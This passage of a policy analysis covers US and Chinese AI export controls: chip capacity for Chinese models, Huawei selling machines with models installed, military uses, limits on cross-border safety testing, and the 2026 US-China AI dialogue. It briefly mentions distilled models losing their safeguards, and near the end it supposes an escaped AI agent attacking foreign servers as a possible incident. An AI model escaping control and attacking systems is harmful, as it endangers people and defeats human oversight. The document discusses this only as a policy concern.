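China probably has enough chips for the foreign part of this demand. The leading Chinese models handled about 111 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of November, or 184 million a second. Nearly all of those tokens were prompts, and an Ascend 910 can process about 5,700 prompt tokens a second for a model like R1. The traffic would therefore need about 32,000 chips running nonstop, or perhaps 100,000 to allow for busy hours. Even 100,000 is under a tenth of Huawei's annual output. American hosts also serve part of this traffic on their own Nvidia chips. Domestic users need far more capacity than that, and they compete for the same Chinese chips.

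Huawei could sell chips and models abroad as a package. The October draft would not restrict finished chips or published weights, so Huawei could ship a machine with DeepSeek or Kimi already installed. A government that bought one would not need an American cloud or an American model, and no foreign company could read its data. Judging by the results for CloudMatrix384, a 384-chip machine would serve about 23,000 people at once at 20 tokens a second each. Ten of these machines would take less than 0.3% of Huawei's yearly chip output. China's chip shortage would therefore not stop Huawei from equipping ministries in many countries, but it would rule out building large commercial clouds there.

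Washington has tried to discourage such sales. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A poorer country that cannot get Nvidia chips quickly may still take the risk, so Sacks's worry has some merit. He is most concerned about governments choosing their first system, because they are likely to stay with the supplier whose tools their staff have learned.

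### What Beijing's controls protect and what they cost

Beijing's controls would protect China's sensitive data, its systems for power grids and weapons, and its unpublished methods. They cannot preserve a lead over American labs, because Chinese labs do not have one. The protections matter more against competitors that are behind Chinese labs, such as a lab in another country that might otherwise buy a Chinese start-up for its technology.

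Beijing's controls have done little harm so far, since registration has been quick and has not stopped large open releases. The harm would grow sharply if officials began to refuse licences for new open releases, because openness is one of the few advantages Chinese labs have abroad. Schaefer also describes a risk in having no controls. If criminals used a Chinese open model to attack another country, or China itself, Beijing would be blamed after years of promoting itself as a responsible power in AI.

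Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, argues that China has moved from defending itself against other countries' technology blockades to managing technology of its own, and that its numerical thresholds could become a reference for international rules. It contrasts them with the American approach of sorting countries into friends and rivals. This overstates the difference, because the Chinese draft also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Other governments may still find a numerical threshold, such as 2 trillion parameters, easier to copy than a list of America's allies.

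Beijing's proposed limits on foreign access to Chinese models would give it much less bargaining power than its controls on rare earths. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths, and carmakers abroad faced shortages within weeks. When it announced wider controls that October, Washington agreed to suspend a major export rule for a year in exchange for a pause in those controls. A lab or customer that loses access to new Chinese models can keep using the old ones or switch to an American model, which costs more but does the same job. Washington has also been removing DeepSeek from its own agencies, so a threat to withhold it would not worry many officials there. American start-ups that depend on cheap Chinese models would suffer, but they have little influence on export policy.

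Beijing has more influence in two other areas. It decides whether Chinese companies may import Nvidia's chips, which directly affects the income of one of America's largest companies. The draft also covers 12 solar technologies, in an industry where Chinese manufacturers dominate and foreign buyers have few alternatives.

### Military use

American officials defend the controls mainly out of concern that China's armed forces would use better chips and models for cyberattacks, intelligence and weapons. Anthropic adds that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a lab could pass on the model's abilities to the military or security services without those safeguards. BIS has nevertheless licensed chip sales to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

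Huang said in July 2025 that the Chinese military would not build on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. This is plausible for weapons that must work in a war but less convincing for research. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on Llama, a model that Meta publishes openly.

Chip controls also do little to limit military uses of AI that need few chips. Recognising a ship in a satellite picture or sorting intercepted messages takes a few hundred, which any large military can get. The controls matter more for uses that depend on frontier models, most clearly for finding unknown flaws in software. Chinese models were well behind in the British and American tests of this skill, so the controls may be protecting a valuable lead, though Moonshot could close part of the gap just by training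 for it.

China has the same worry about the United States, as the alarm over Mythos showed. The Pentagon had already given Chinese officials grounds for suspicion in July 2025, when it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In response, Beijing's draft would ban the export of agents built mainly for defence. This would keep Chinese military software in the country but would not stop a foreign army from using a general-purpose Chinese model. The MIT licence on DeepSeek-V4-Pro allows anyone, including the United States, to use the model for military purposes.

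### Talking while restricting

In *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, Hsiao (2026) wrote in July that Beijing's limits would mirror Washington's and that both governments increasingly treated the best models as strategic assets. Such controls could make cooperation on safety harder, partly by keeping each country's testers from using the other's models. CAISI has been able to evaluate DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 because anyone can use them. Chinese testers have no legitimate access to Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. If Beijing also closed its models to foreigners, neither side could check the other's claims about what its models can do.

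Even a partial restriction would reduce what testers learn. The British and American teams examined K3 before Moonshot published the weights, and Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a few tests. In a related argument for open weights, Yuyuan Tantian says that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so many institutions can do the testing.

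The draft could also hinder shared defence. It would require a licence to export AI that finds software flaws, so a Chinese lab would have to apply before giving such a tool to a foreign software maker that needs it to repair those flaws. Joint research abroad would get an automatic licence, but the ministry has not said whether that would cover this kind of tool.

Controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for all AI, while the Chinese text refers only to AI (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The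 next exchange was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

This is a modest result, since the leaders signed no formal AI agreement and American officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the talks began, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. The paper argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first emergency. The published wording does not define an incident. An escaped agent attacking foreign servers would presumably count, but a government might be slow to report one if doing so revealed how capable its models were.

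Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Earlier talks produced one firm commitment, a November 2024 joint statement that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It did not require either country to give up any commercial or technical advantage.

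Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, during a Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc that lasted until the 1990s. The embargo did not prevent the hotline because neither side had to share any technology. An AI incident channel can work the same way if it only carries warnings. But joint testing of dangerous models would need access that both governments are now learning to restrict.
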